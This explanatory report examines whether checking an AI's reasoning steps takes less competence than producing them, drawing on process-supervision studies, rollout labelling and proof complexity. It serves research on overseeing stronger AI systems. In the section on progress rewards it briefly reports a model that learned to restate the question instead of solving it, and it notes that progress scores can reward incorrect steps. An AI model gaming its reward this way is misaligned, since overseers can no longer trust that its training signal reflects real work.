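# Does checking a reasoning step require the competence to produce it?

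## Step labels and the claim that checking is easier than producing

Step-by-step supervision trains or filters an AI system by judging each step of its written reasoning rather than only its final answer. AI safety researchers are interested in it because, if judging one step is easier than finding the whole argument, people or weaker models could oversee a system that reasons better than they do. How well this works depends on how much competence the judging requires. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where there is usually an agreed right answer, and it is much less clear what happens in fields without one.

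### How a model's reasoning comes to have steps

Given a mathematics problem, a language model will usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it commits to an answer. The model does not have to mark where one step ends and the next begins, so the people who build checkers have to choose a rule for dividing the text. *ConfSpec* (2026), a method for speeding up such reasoning, counts any stretch of text that ends in a blank line as a step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), which uses checkers to choose among a model's reasoning steps, also splits the text at phrases such as "for example" and "similarly", and allows 10 to 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) per step. A step can therefore be a line of algebra or a passage of more than a thousand words, and how hard it is to judge depends partly on the rule used to divide the text.

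The generator is the model or person that writes the reasoning, and the checker (often called the "verifier" in papers) is the model, person or program that judges it.

Outcome supervision judges only a solution's final answer. In the form that *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes, a model samples several solutions to a task and a program rewards each one whose final answer matches a reference answer, so nobody has to read the reasoning. Step supervision, or process supervision, attaches a judgement, called a step label, to each step. Developers use these labels to train a second model, called a process reward model, which scores every step of solutions that no one has labelled. They can use the scores to pick the best of many solutions, or as the reward when they further train the model that generates the solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward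 Models* (2025) sorts the sources of labels into human annotation, automated methods and mixtures of the two, and describes a trade-off between how faithful the labels are and how many developers can obtain.

A school problem shows the difference. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reproduces the screen its labelers used. The problem on the screen is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The labeler sees the problem, the correct answer (14) and the model's lines, and marks each line in turn. Here is a four-line solution, with an error added to the last line for illustration.

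| Line | Text of the step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7. | correct |
| 2 | Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | correct |
| 3 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | correct |
| 4 | So 5x = 6x − 7, and x = 7. | incorrect |

The fourth line multiplies out the bracket wrongly. Twice 7 is 14, so the correct equation is 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. Under outcome supervision, the whole solution gets a single mark of "wrong", and whoever trains on that mark has to work out where the error is. Under step supervision, the first three lines pass and the fourth fails. This method is appealing because the labeler only has to multiply out one bracket to fail the fourth line, and does not need to have thought of naming the numerator x or setting up the equation.

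### The checker as a function

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a definition that makes "checking a step" precise. Write x₀ for the problem and x₁, x₂, …, xₜ for the steps so far. A checker is a function h that takes the problem and these steps and returns YES or NO:

h(x₀, (x₁, …, xₜ)) = YES if xₜ is a legitimate inference from x₀ and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, and NO otherwise.

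To check a complete solution, we run h on every prefix, starting with the first step, then the first two steps, and so on to the end. If every run returns YES, the checker accepts the solution. Otherwise, the first NO marks the first faulty step. On the fraction problem, a correct checker returns YES three times and then NO.

The definition is stricter than ordinary usage in some ways and looser in others. The checker gets only the problem and the earlier steps, without a reference solution, the final answer or any later steps. It has to say whether each step is legitimate, but not whether the steps complete the proof, and it may return anything once an earlier step is faulty. Practice follows this last convention fairly closely. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, a language model (GPT-4.1) marks the first incorrect step of each solution, every step before it receives the label "correct",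 and training ignores every step after it.

A process reward model returns a probability, whereas h returns YES or NO. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities to score the whole solution, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. If the four lines above scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10, the solution would score about 0.09. They note that this rule slightly disfavours long solutions. For example, a solution with twenty steps at 0.95 each would score only 0.36.

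### Two kinds of error

A checker commits a false acceptance when it passes a wrong step, and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. (Papers disagree over which of these is a "false positive", so the plainer names are safer.)

Both founding studies of step supervision contain examples of checking errors. In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator wrote that there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, since there are five colours. There are ten, because Bob then holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him. The process reward model accepted the incorrect step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based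 feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) contains a false rejection, in which an annotator marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the final answer, though the researchers would have called it correct.

Plain accuracy, the share of all steps that the checker judges correctly, summarizes these errors poorly when most steps are correct. In the labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, about 73% of the steps were correct, so a checker that accepted everything would be right about 73% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct steps that the checker accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects. In an invented example, three checkers judge the same 100 steps, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

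| Checker | Correct steps accepted (of 80) | Wrong steps accepted (of 20) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Moderate | 72 | 6 | 86% | 80% |
| Strict | 56 | 1 | 75% | 82.5% |

The moderate checker accepts 90% of the correct steps and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, an average of 80%. The strict checker catches 19 of the 20 mistakes, but its plain accuracy is lower than that of the checker that accepts every step.

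Balanced accuracy weighs false acceptance and false rejection equally, which may not suit every user. For oversight, false acceptance looks like the worse error, since one wrong step can ruin everything built on it. But false rejection can also cause failures. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of step checkers that guide generators, constructs a case in which the checker rejects a correct step and the generator proposes only wrong ones after that. The combined system must then accept a mistake or give up.

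### The two founding studies

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and step supervision on a natural-language task, using the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. They first tested candidate annotators on solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three of four right to join the annotator pool, and 21 of 91 did. That is a low pass rate for grade-school arithmetic, though it may reflect care and patience as much as mathematical skill.

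The annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if a solver would have to undo it before reaching the right solution. After cleaning, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

The kind of supervision hardly affected how often final answers were right. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions, which the study counts as a process-based method, got 22.3% wrong. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among solutions with a right final answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. When a process reward model chose among the second model's solutions, the figure fell to 3.5%.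 In one example of a right answer with a wrong step, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model on final-answer labels alone. An unplanned finding was that its verdicts agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps but with its own training labels on only 77%. They suspect that a model learns to recognise a correct step more easily than it learns to work out the final answer. They warn against generalising, because a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics, but in other fields it may.

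The human labels were less reliable for solutions with right final answers. In the training data, annotators agreed 92% of the time on where the first mistake was. On the test solutions, all of which had right final answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was correct, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was only 0.34. The faults behind right answers are subtler than the clear-cut mistakes that tend to come with wrong ones. Outcome supervision cannot catch these subtler faults, so the annotators were least consistent where step labels had the most to add.

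Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), a harder problem set (MATH), and far more labels. They released about 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as PRM800K, a dataset researchers still use. Labelers first had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. They then marked each step positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative one. To make the labels more informative, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

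The resulting process reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well ahead of a reward model trained on final answers. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process model scored 72.9% and the final-answer model 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the DeepMind result to scale, since the two methods perform about equally with few step labels, but step supervision does better with many, even on final answers.

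Both teams expected people to be able to judge steps, partly because a step label is a narrow request. Lightman and colleagues point out that when the final answer can't be easily checked, judging a solution comes down to finding its first mistake anyway, so asking for the location adds little work. They also regard step-by-step feedback as easier for people to interpret. Uesato and colleagues had a practical reason as well. They first asked annotators to write a corrected version of the faulty step, but they could not specify that task precisely enough or measure agreement on it, so they had annotators mark the step instead, which worked. This is some evidence that judging is easier to organise than producing, which is a weaker claim than that judging takes less ability.

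Neither study shows that checking a step takes less ability than producing it, and neither measured how often its labelers could solve the problems unaided. Both gave labelers help that the function h does not get. DeepMind's annotators had a reference solution, and OpenAI's had the final answer, which the team supplied because it can help labelers sort out their own misunderstandings. OpenAI's instructions also required even a neutral step to contain only computations that are easy to verify, and a step that fell short of neutral was negative. Some of the ease with which people judged these steps therefore came from the rules.

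Neither team claimed that the method would work in every subject. Uesato and colleagues say that step supervision generally requires more human understanding than outcome supervision. In their example of computer chip layout, anyone can reward low power consumption, but judging individual design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the company's announcement of its results, presents training models on reasoning "endorsed by humans" as a benefit for alignment, and adds that no one knows how far the findings extend beyond mathematics.

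### The argument in four premises

The expectation that checking is easier than producing is called the generation-verification gap. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes states of reasoning as points and valid inferences as arrows between them. The generator has to find a route from the problem to the solution, while the checker only has to confirm that each arrow on a proposed route exists. This assumes that the checker can recognise a valid arrow, which is the point in dispute. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that the term covers several different phenomena, such as recognising a name on a list being easier than recalling it. That kind of gap need not carry over to the steps of a proof.

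The most striking reasoning example in the founding studies is a trigonometry problem (simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°) that Lightman and colleagues' generator solved in only 0.1% of its attempts. The process reward model, which came from the same base model, recognised a correct solution when the generator produced one. Lightman and colleagues chose the example to show the reward model at its best, so it proves that such cases exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

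Set out in full, the case for letting weaker judges supervise stronger reasoners runs as follows.

1. A checker can judge a step from what precedes it. This would fail for a step that depends on a lemma nobody has stated, or on a condition so far back in the text that the checker loses track of it.
2. Judging a step takes less ability than finding it. The trouble here would be a step that the checker can confirm only by rediscovering the reason for it, or one that uses a method the checker has never met.
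3. If every step passes, the whole solution is sound. A single false acceptance is enough to break this, and so is a set of valid steps that leaves out a case the problem required.
4. So a weaker judge can oversee a stronger reasoner. Even if the other three hold, judging might take less ability than finding and still take more than the weaker judge has.

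## What a step label can mean, and what each meaning asks of the checker

A labeler who marks a step "correct" may mean that it follows from the problem and the earlier steps (valid), that it gives enough of the argument for a reader to see why it follows (justified), or that it moves closer to a solution (useful). The function h covers only validity, but the human labels in the founding studies mix all three. DeepMind's rule against steps that a solver would have to undo concerns usefulness, and OpenAI's rule against hard-to-verify computations concerns justification.

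### One problem, four first steps

Two numbers, a and b, add up to 10 and multiply to 21, and the task is to find the sum of their squares. Each row of this table is a possible first step.

| First step | Valid | Justified | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)² = 100, so a² + 2ab + b² = 100. | yes | yes | yes |
| a² + b² = 58. | yes | no | yes |
| 3a + 3b = 30. | yes | yes | no |
| The only whole numbers that multiply to 21 are 3 and 7, so these are the numbers. | no | no | yes |

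After expanding (a + b)², the solver needs only one subtraction, 100 − 42 = 58, to get the answer. The claim that a² + b² = 58, given without derivation, is true, but a reader who wants to confirm it has to find the algebra. Tripling the sum is correct and obvious but doesn't help find the answer. The claim about 3 and 7 overlooks 1 × 21, and the numbers in the problem need not be whole. Even so, 3 and 7 are the right numbers, and a solver who squares and adds them gets 58.

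*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the criteria that researchers use and sorts them into four. Its "validity" and "utility" match valid and useful here. Its "coherence", which requires the earlier steps to supply whatever a step relies on, is close to justified. The fourth, "groundedness", is agreement with the facts given in the problem, which this report treats as part of validity. Lee and Hockenmaier regard coherence as the most subjective of the four. Two teams annotated explanations from the same collection of science questions, and one treated "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step while the other did not. People can disagree in the same way about whether a missing lemma counts as a gap in a proof.

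Scoring guides that list the criteria separately can still mix them. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a grader rates faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality from 1 to 5. The grader lowers the factuality score for "unsupported assumptions", even though an unsupported assumption can be true.

Results depend on what a step label means. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a finding from ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, that up to 51.8% of the solutions with right answers to its olympiad-level problems contained invalid reasoning. They also found that checkers that were good at spotting contradictions between steps tended to be good at spotting missing premises, so skill at judging validity probably carries over to justification. Skill carried over less well between validity and usefulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that validity is the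 property that best supports claims about a model's reasoning ability, and recommends testing it mechanically where possible, such as by redoing the arithmetic, rather than by asking whether a step looks plausible.

### Four abilities

What a checker needs depends on the label and on the step. It helps to separate four abilities:

- search, which is finding a route to a goal when nobody has pointed one out;
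- background knowledge, meaning facts and methods that the text does not supply;
- inference, which is seeing whether a conclusion follows from premises already in view;
- sustained attention, which is keeping track of conditions and definitions over a long text.

Confirming the expansion of (a + b)² takes inference and one piece of school algebra. Confirming 58 when it is given without the expansion also takes a little search, because the checker has to think of squaring the sum. If the condition ab = 21 appeared thirty pages earlier, the inference would be no harder, but the checker would need more attention to make it.

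Outside mathematics, the checker often lacks the necessary knowledge. For example, a treatment plan for a patient with failing kidneys might contain the step "The patient weighs 70 kg and the usual dose of gentamicin is 5 mg per kg a day, so give 350 mg a day." The multiplication is right, but the kidneys clear gentamicin (an antibiotic) from the blood, so at the usual daily dose it could build up to harmful levels in this patient. A checker who reasons perfectly but knows no pharmacology would pass the step, while even a pharmacist who could not have made the diagnosis behind the plan would reject it. Checking can therefore take less ability than producing and still be beyond a checker who lacks one fact. The checker could solve this by looking the fact up, but would first have to suspect that there was something to look up.

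*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra information helps a language model choose among candidate fixes for software bugs. When the model could also read the surrounding code, its accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect fix rose from 54% to 59% (counting ties as half right), and the share of bugs fixed rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. The candidates were the same in both conditions, so these modest gains came from what the model could see. The model judged whole fixes, however, not individual steps.

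There is also some evidence that judging an inference is a separate skill from matching a step against a source. Lee and Hockenmaier report that a model trained to judge whether one sentence supports another did well at deciding whether steps agreed with the given facts, but scored more than 10 points below prompted language models at deciding whether steps followed logically.

Little data exists on how these abilities combine in expert fields. Lee and Hockenmaier name medicine, law and finance as areas where a checker would need both the right documents and expert skill. They say that existing datasets mostly cover either very simple questions or a few narrow domains such as olympiad mathematics.

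### Usefulness can be harder to judge than the problem is to solve

A step's usefulness depends on what could follow it, so judging usefulness may require search. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this search is as hard as any problem in a large, well-studied class.

Their example uses Boolean circuits. A circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, combines them with operations such as AND, OR and NOT, and outputs 0 or 1. The task is to find inputs that make the output 1. A finished answer is easy to check by running the circuit once. Suppose instead that a solver sets the inputs one at a time and a checker has to judge each choice. A choice is good if at least one way of setting the remaining inputs still makes the output 1. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call such a step "progressing-sound". Their definition also requires the step to bring the solver closer to the end,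 which setting an input always does.

1. Take any circuit ψ(u), however complicated, and build a larger circuit C(x, u) = x OR ψ(u).
2. Before the solver fixes anything, a solution certainly exists, because x = 1 makes C output 1 whatever u is.
3. Suppose the solver sets x = 0. Now C outputs 1 only when ψ does. The choice is therefore good exactly when some u makes ψ output 1.

A checker that could always judge this choice could decide whether an arbitrary circuit has a solution. That problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every circuit. If ψ has 100 inputs, trying every combination takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs. The solver, however, can finish the original problem just by setting x to 1. So when "correct" means "useful", judging a step can take far more work than solving the whole problem. This contradicts the second premise of the case for weak supervisors, that judging a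 step takes less ability than finding it.

The result also applies to a checker that rarely catches a bad choice. If a fast checker never rejected a good choice and caught a bad one only 1% of the time, running it 110 times with fresh randomness would catch a bad choice with probability of about two-thirds. That would give a fast randomized method for recognising circuits with no solution, and most complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists.

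The result applies only to a single procedure that must work on every circuit, and the circuits that come up in practice may be much easier. It also does not carry over directly to deduction, because deriving a valid consequence never destroys a solution. A solver who has written the unhelpful line 3a + 3b = 30 can still reach 58. The circuit example is closer to steps that commit the solver to a plan, such as "it is enough to prove the following stronger statement". The inference is valid, but the plan cannot succeed if the stronger statement is false, and a checker may have no way to know this without trying to prove or refute the statement.

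### Labels made from rollouts

Developers often estimate a step's usefulness by testing whether solutions that continue from it reach the correct answer. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to that answer, which let them label steps without human annotators. A model called a completer continues the solution from the step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A "soft" label is the share of these completions that end correctly, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

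The checker in this method is a solver with an answer key. A competent solver would reach 58 from every line in the table above, so the useless step and the invalid step would both receive full marks. A weak solver would fail to reach it from any of the four, so the method would reject three valid steps.

Wang and colleagues tested their labels against their own judgements of 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels matched those judgements 86% of the time. More rollouts made the hard labels worse, which the team attributes to false acceptance. This is plausible, because if a completer recovers from a given wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 34% with four rollouts and 57% with eight. Soft labels do not have this problem, and they moved closer to the human judgements as the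 number of rollouts increased.

Label quality also depended on how well the completer could solve the problems. Larger completers gave better labels. When Wang and colleagues removed the questions behind those 160 steps from a completer's training data, its labels became markedly worse, and they inferred that a completer should learn the questions in advance. A supervisor of this kind does best on problems it has already studied, but overseeing a stronger reasoner requires judging unfamiliar ones.

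*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) later reduced the number of rollouts needed by using binary search to find the first error. The completer starts from the middle of the solution, and the outcome determines which half to search next. For a solution of 16 steps with eight rollouts at each point tested, that takes about 32 rollouts instead of 128. The search assumes that failure means an error has already occurred, but a completer can also fail from a correct step.

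On harder problems the labels look much less reliable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement of only 61% to 67% across seven completers. A completer with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 1.5 billion. A better solver fails less often from correct steps, which reduces false rejection, but it also repairs wrong steps more often, which increases false acceptance. These opposite effects may explain the apparent conflict with the *Math-Shepherd* result. Xie and colleagues used a second model to find rollouts that reached the right answer by correcting the step being labelled, and stopped counting those as successes. In the best case, this raised agreement from 61% to 71%. They argue that the correctness of a step should not depend on who continues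 from it. That is true of validity, but a rollout measures usefulness, which does depend on the solver.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team found the same confusion in models trained on such labels. They trained process reward models on three kinds of label and tested each model in two ways. On ProcessBench, the model had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. In the other test, the model picked one of eight solutions and was scored only on that solution's final answer.

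| Source of training labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking a right answer from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement of each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three kinds of label rank in opposite orders on the two tests. This is suggestive, but the scores in the last column span only one percentage point, and all three are below the 66.2% scored by taking the most common of the eight answers. The differences in finding errors are much larger, and they depend on difficulty. Rollout labels beat human labels on grade-school problems, 74.0 to 68.2, but lost on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, 19.8 to 44.3. The comparison between rollouts and the language model's judgements is the cleanest because both covered the same solutions, while the human labels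 covered different ones.

Several teams now combine the two kinds of evidence. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which rollouts and the language model agreed on the location of the first error. This removed about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. *Athena* (2025) keeps rollout labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step separate labels for correctness and for the chance of reaching the right answer, which avoids confusing the two. Making the rollout labels still requires a reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that such labels remove the need for a human annotator but still depend on the final target.

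### Rewarding progress

If usefulness depends on the solver, it matters which solver makes the labels. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that it should not be the generator itself, and that it can be a weaker model. They call the model that completes the solutions a prover, and they score a step by the change it makes:

progress = (prover's chance of success after the step) − (prover's chance of success before it)

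This differs from a plain rollout label, which uses only the chance of success after the step. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a search that keeps the best two partial solutions at each stage. One partial solution has a 0.60 chance of success, and its three possible next steps lead to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. Another has a 0.30 chance, and its next steps lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. Ranking by chance of success keeps 0.70 and 0.55, even though the step to 0.55 lowered the chance. Ranking by progress keeps the step from 0.60 to 0.70 and the step from 0.30 to 0.50. In practice, Setlur and colleagues add the two scores together, so that the search favors both strong partial solutions and good steps from weak ones.

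A progress label also handles steps like 3a + 3b = 30. A strong prover succeeds both before and after such a step, so the step scores zero, whereas a plain rollout label would give it the top score. The difference matters in training, because a model that Setlur and colleagues rewarded with a strong prover's success rates learned to restate the question and never solved it.

But a prover that succeeds from everywhere gives every step zero, including the good ones, and so does a prover that always fails. Setlur and colleagues state what a prover needs in a theorem about one small training update. Write A_μ for a step's progress under the prover and A_π for its progress under the generator. Up to a positive constant, the generator's expected improvement is at least

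Var(A_μ) + E(A_μ · A_π)

where both terms range over the steps that the generator writes. The variance is large when the prover's success depends heavily on which step it starts from. The other term is positive when prover and generator tend to favour the same steps, and negative when they disagree. A prover therefore has to tell steps apart without disagreeing too much with the generator. Nothing in the condition requires it to be the better solver.

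An invented example shows how a weaker prover can satisfy it. A generator is equally likely to write a good step or a poor one. It succeeds 90% of the time after the good step and 80% of the time after the poor one, so its own progress values are +0.05 and −0.05. Suppose each prover below is also equally likely to write either step.

| Prover | Success after good step | Success after poor step | Variance | Agreement term | Sum |
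|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The generator itself | 90% | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Weaker, sensitive to the step | 50% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weaker, slightly prefers the poor step | 30% | 34% | 0.0004 | −0.001 | −0.0006 |

The theorem guarantees ten times as much improvement with the sensitive weaker prover as with the generator's own judgement, because the prover rarely recovers from a poor step that the generator can usually recover from. With the last prover, it guarantees no improvement. The theorem assumes that all these chances are known exactly, but a trained reward model can only approximate them.

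Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on competition mathematics with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Search guided by progress scores was 8 to 10% more accurate than picking among complete solutions with a reward model trained on final answers. It also needed less computing for the same accuracy, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to the paper's abstract and 5 to 10 according to its detailed results. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards to final-answer rewards raised accuracy by more than 7%, and matched the accuracy of final-answer rewards alone with about a sixth as many training samples. Some of the best provers were weaker than the model they helped. The 9-billion model was a better prover for the 27-billion generator than the 27-billion model was, and in reinforcement learning the 2-billion model was the best prover for both the 2-billion and the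 9-billion generators.

This is evidence that a weaker model can supply useful step labels to a stronger one, but the labels don't show that a step is valid. Setlur and colleagues expect that a generator may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer, and progress scores can reward those steps. The labels also depend on comparing the weaker prover's final answers with known ones, which an overseer may not have, since someone must already have solved the training problems. If the prover never reaches the right answer to a problem, every step on that problem gets a score of zero.

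## When checking is provably easier than finding

Rollout labels depend on someone knowing the answer in advance. For some problems this is unnecessary, because anyone can confirm a proposed answer without having seen it before. Factoring is the standard example. A checker can confirm the step "8051 = 83 × 97" with one multiplication. A solver given only 8051, who tries dividing it by each prime in turn, reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt.

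The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can confirm a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difficulty. With factoring, the checker doesn't have to retrace the solver's steps. Cook observes that people tend to assume the checker does, and so expect checking and solving to take similar effort. A solver who notices that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) can skip the search, but the check is still the same multiplication.

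The checker here saves work, which isn't quite the same as needing less ability. Dividing by every prime takes more steps than multiplying, but hardly more skill. Most of the theory below measures work in this sense, so it applies most directly to search and much less to background knowledge, which a checker may also need.

### NP and proof systems

Computer scientists compare finding with checking by how fast the work of each grows with the length of the input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of operations stays below some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time procedure can always answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a string of polynomial length that a polynomial-time procedure can check. For example, 83 is a certificate for the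 question "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 89?"

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, gave a similar definition for proofs. (This is Stephen Cook, a different Cook.) Let L be the set of true statements that we want to prove. A proof system for L is a function f with two properties:

- a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time for any string x;
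- the outputs of f are exactly the members of L.

If f(x) = y, then x is a proof of y. The second property means every truth in L has a proof and no falsehood does. (f must also give an output for strings that prove nothing, so it sends them to some fixed truth.) Cook and Reckhow call a proof short if its length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the statement.

Under the definition, checking time grows moderately with the length of the proof, but the proof can be any length. *Proof Complexity Notes* describes this lack of a length limit as the only difference between a proof system and NP.

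A proof can be too long to check even when each step is easy. Truth tables, for example, are a proof system for tautologies, which are formulas that are true whatever truth values their variables take. Each table lists every combination of values with the result for each, and a schoolchild could check any single row. But the number of rows doubles with each extra variable, so nobody could read the whole table for a formula with 100 variables.

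### Pigeons and boxes

Better proof systems avoid most of those rows, but some still need enormous proofs of simple facts. The best-known case is the pigeonhole principle: if n pigeons go into n − 1 boxes, some box contains at least two of them (Worrell, lecture notes).

To write this as a formula, let the variable p(i, j) mean that pigeon i is in box j. We then assume that the principle fails, using one kind of clause to put each pigeon in some box and another to forbid, for each box, each pair of pigeons from sharing it. Twenty pigeons and 19 boxes give 380 variables and 3,630 clauses, which is a small input for a computer.

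Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which lets us infer "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". With two boxes, for example, "pigeon 1 is in box 1 or box 2" and "pigeon 1 is not in box 1, or pigeon 2 is not in box 1" give "pigeon 1 is in box 2, or pigeon 2 is not in box 1". A proof applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. It is hard to think of an easier step to check.

Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs of these formulas. Krajíček notes in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that the lower bound is exponential. Unlike most claims that a problem is hard, this one has been proved without relying on any conjecture.

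The same formulas have proofs of polynomial length in systems that allow abbreviations. Cook and Reckhow used induction. Suppose n pigeons fit into n − 1 boxes without sharing. Remove the last pigeon and the last box, and if another pigeon was in that box, move it to the place that the removed pigeon left empty. Now n − 1 pigeons fit into n − 2 boxes. Repeating this ends with two pigeons in one box, which is impossible. The proof introduces a new variable for each possible position after each move, defined from the old ones:

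q(i, j) = p(i, j) OR (p(i, n − 1) AND p(n, j))

Resolution alone can't define new variables, so every step has to use the original ones. This restriction keeps each step simple but can make the whole proof too long to check. Definitions shorten the proof, but the checker then has to keep track of what each new variable stands for.

### What nobody has proved

Factoring only partly fits this section's title. Checking a proposed factorization is provably fast, but no one has proved that finding one is slow. People believe it is slow because many have tried and failed to find a fast method.

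The general question is whether P equals NP. According to Cook and Reckhow, if it did, one algorithm could take any statement of set theory and any number n, and decide in time polynomial in n whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the algorithm could also test whether a partial proof can be completed, it could write the proof out one symbol at a time. Finding a proof would then be only moderately harder than reading it. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

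Because P and NP are defined by worst cases, a proof that they differ would show only that, for some problems in NP, no procedure is fast on every instance. This is weaker than the slogan "checking is easier than finding" suggests, since some procedure might still be fast on nearly every instance that people care about. Even then, factoring could turn out to be easy, because no one has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

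It is also an open question whether every tautology has a short proof. One combination of truth values that makes a formula false is enough to show that it is not a tautology, but proving that it is one requires ruling out every such combination. Cook and Reckhow showed that some proof system gives every tautology a short proof exactly when NP is closed under complementation, meaning that the "no" answers to NP problems have short certificates too. They conjectured that no conventional system does this, and Krajíček calls the general question the main problem of the field.

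The same asymmetry appears when people look for flaws in reasoning. A flaw may take a long time to find but only a moment to confirm once someone points it out, while a claim that there are no flaws may have no short proof.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's replies

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that people draw too much from P and NP. His argument goes roughly like this:

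1. The intuition that verification is easier than generation often comes from thinking about problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords.
2. Those problems are in NP.
3. NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are easy to verify.
4. The intuition therefore supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation *among problems where verification is easy*.
5. Elsewhere the order can reverse. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

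The first four points seem right. The example in the fifth is weaker because the writer can choose any program, while the checker has to handle every program. One reader of the post gave an example closer to factoring. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, but a checker who receives only 8051 has to factor it. If the writer also supplies the factors, the check becomes easy. Step-by-step supervision similarly requires the generator to supply an argument along with its answer.

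For a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking is never harder than finding if we can choose any proof system, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. But such a checker needs all of the solver's ability, so this result doesn't support the idea that a weaker supervisor can check the solver's work.

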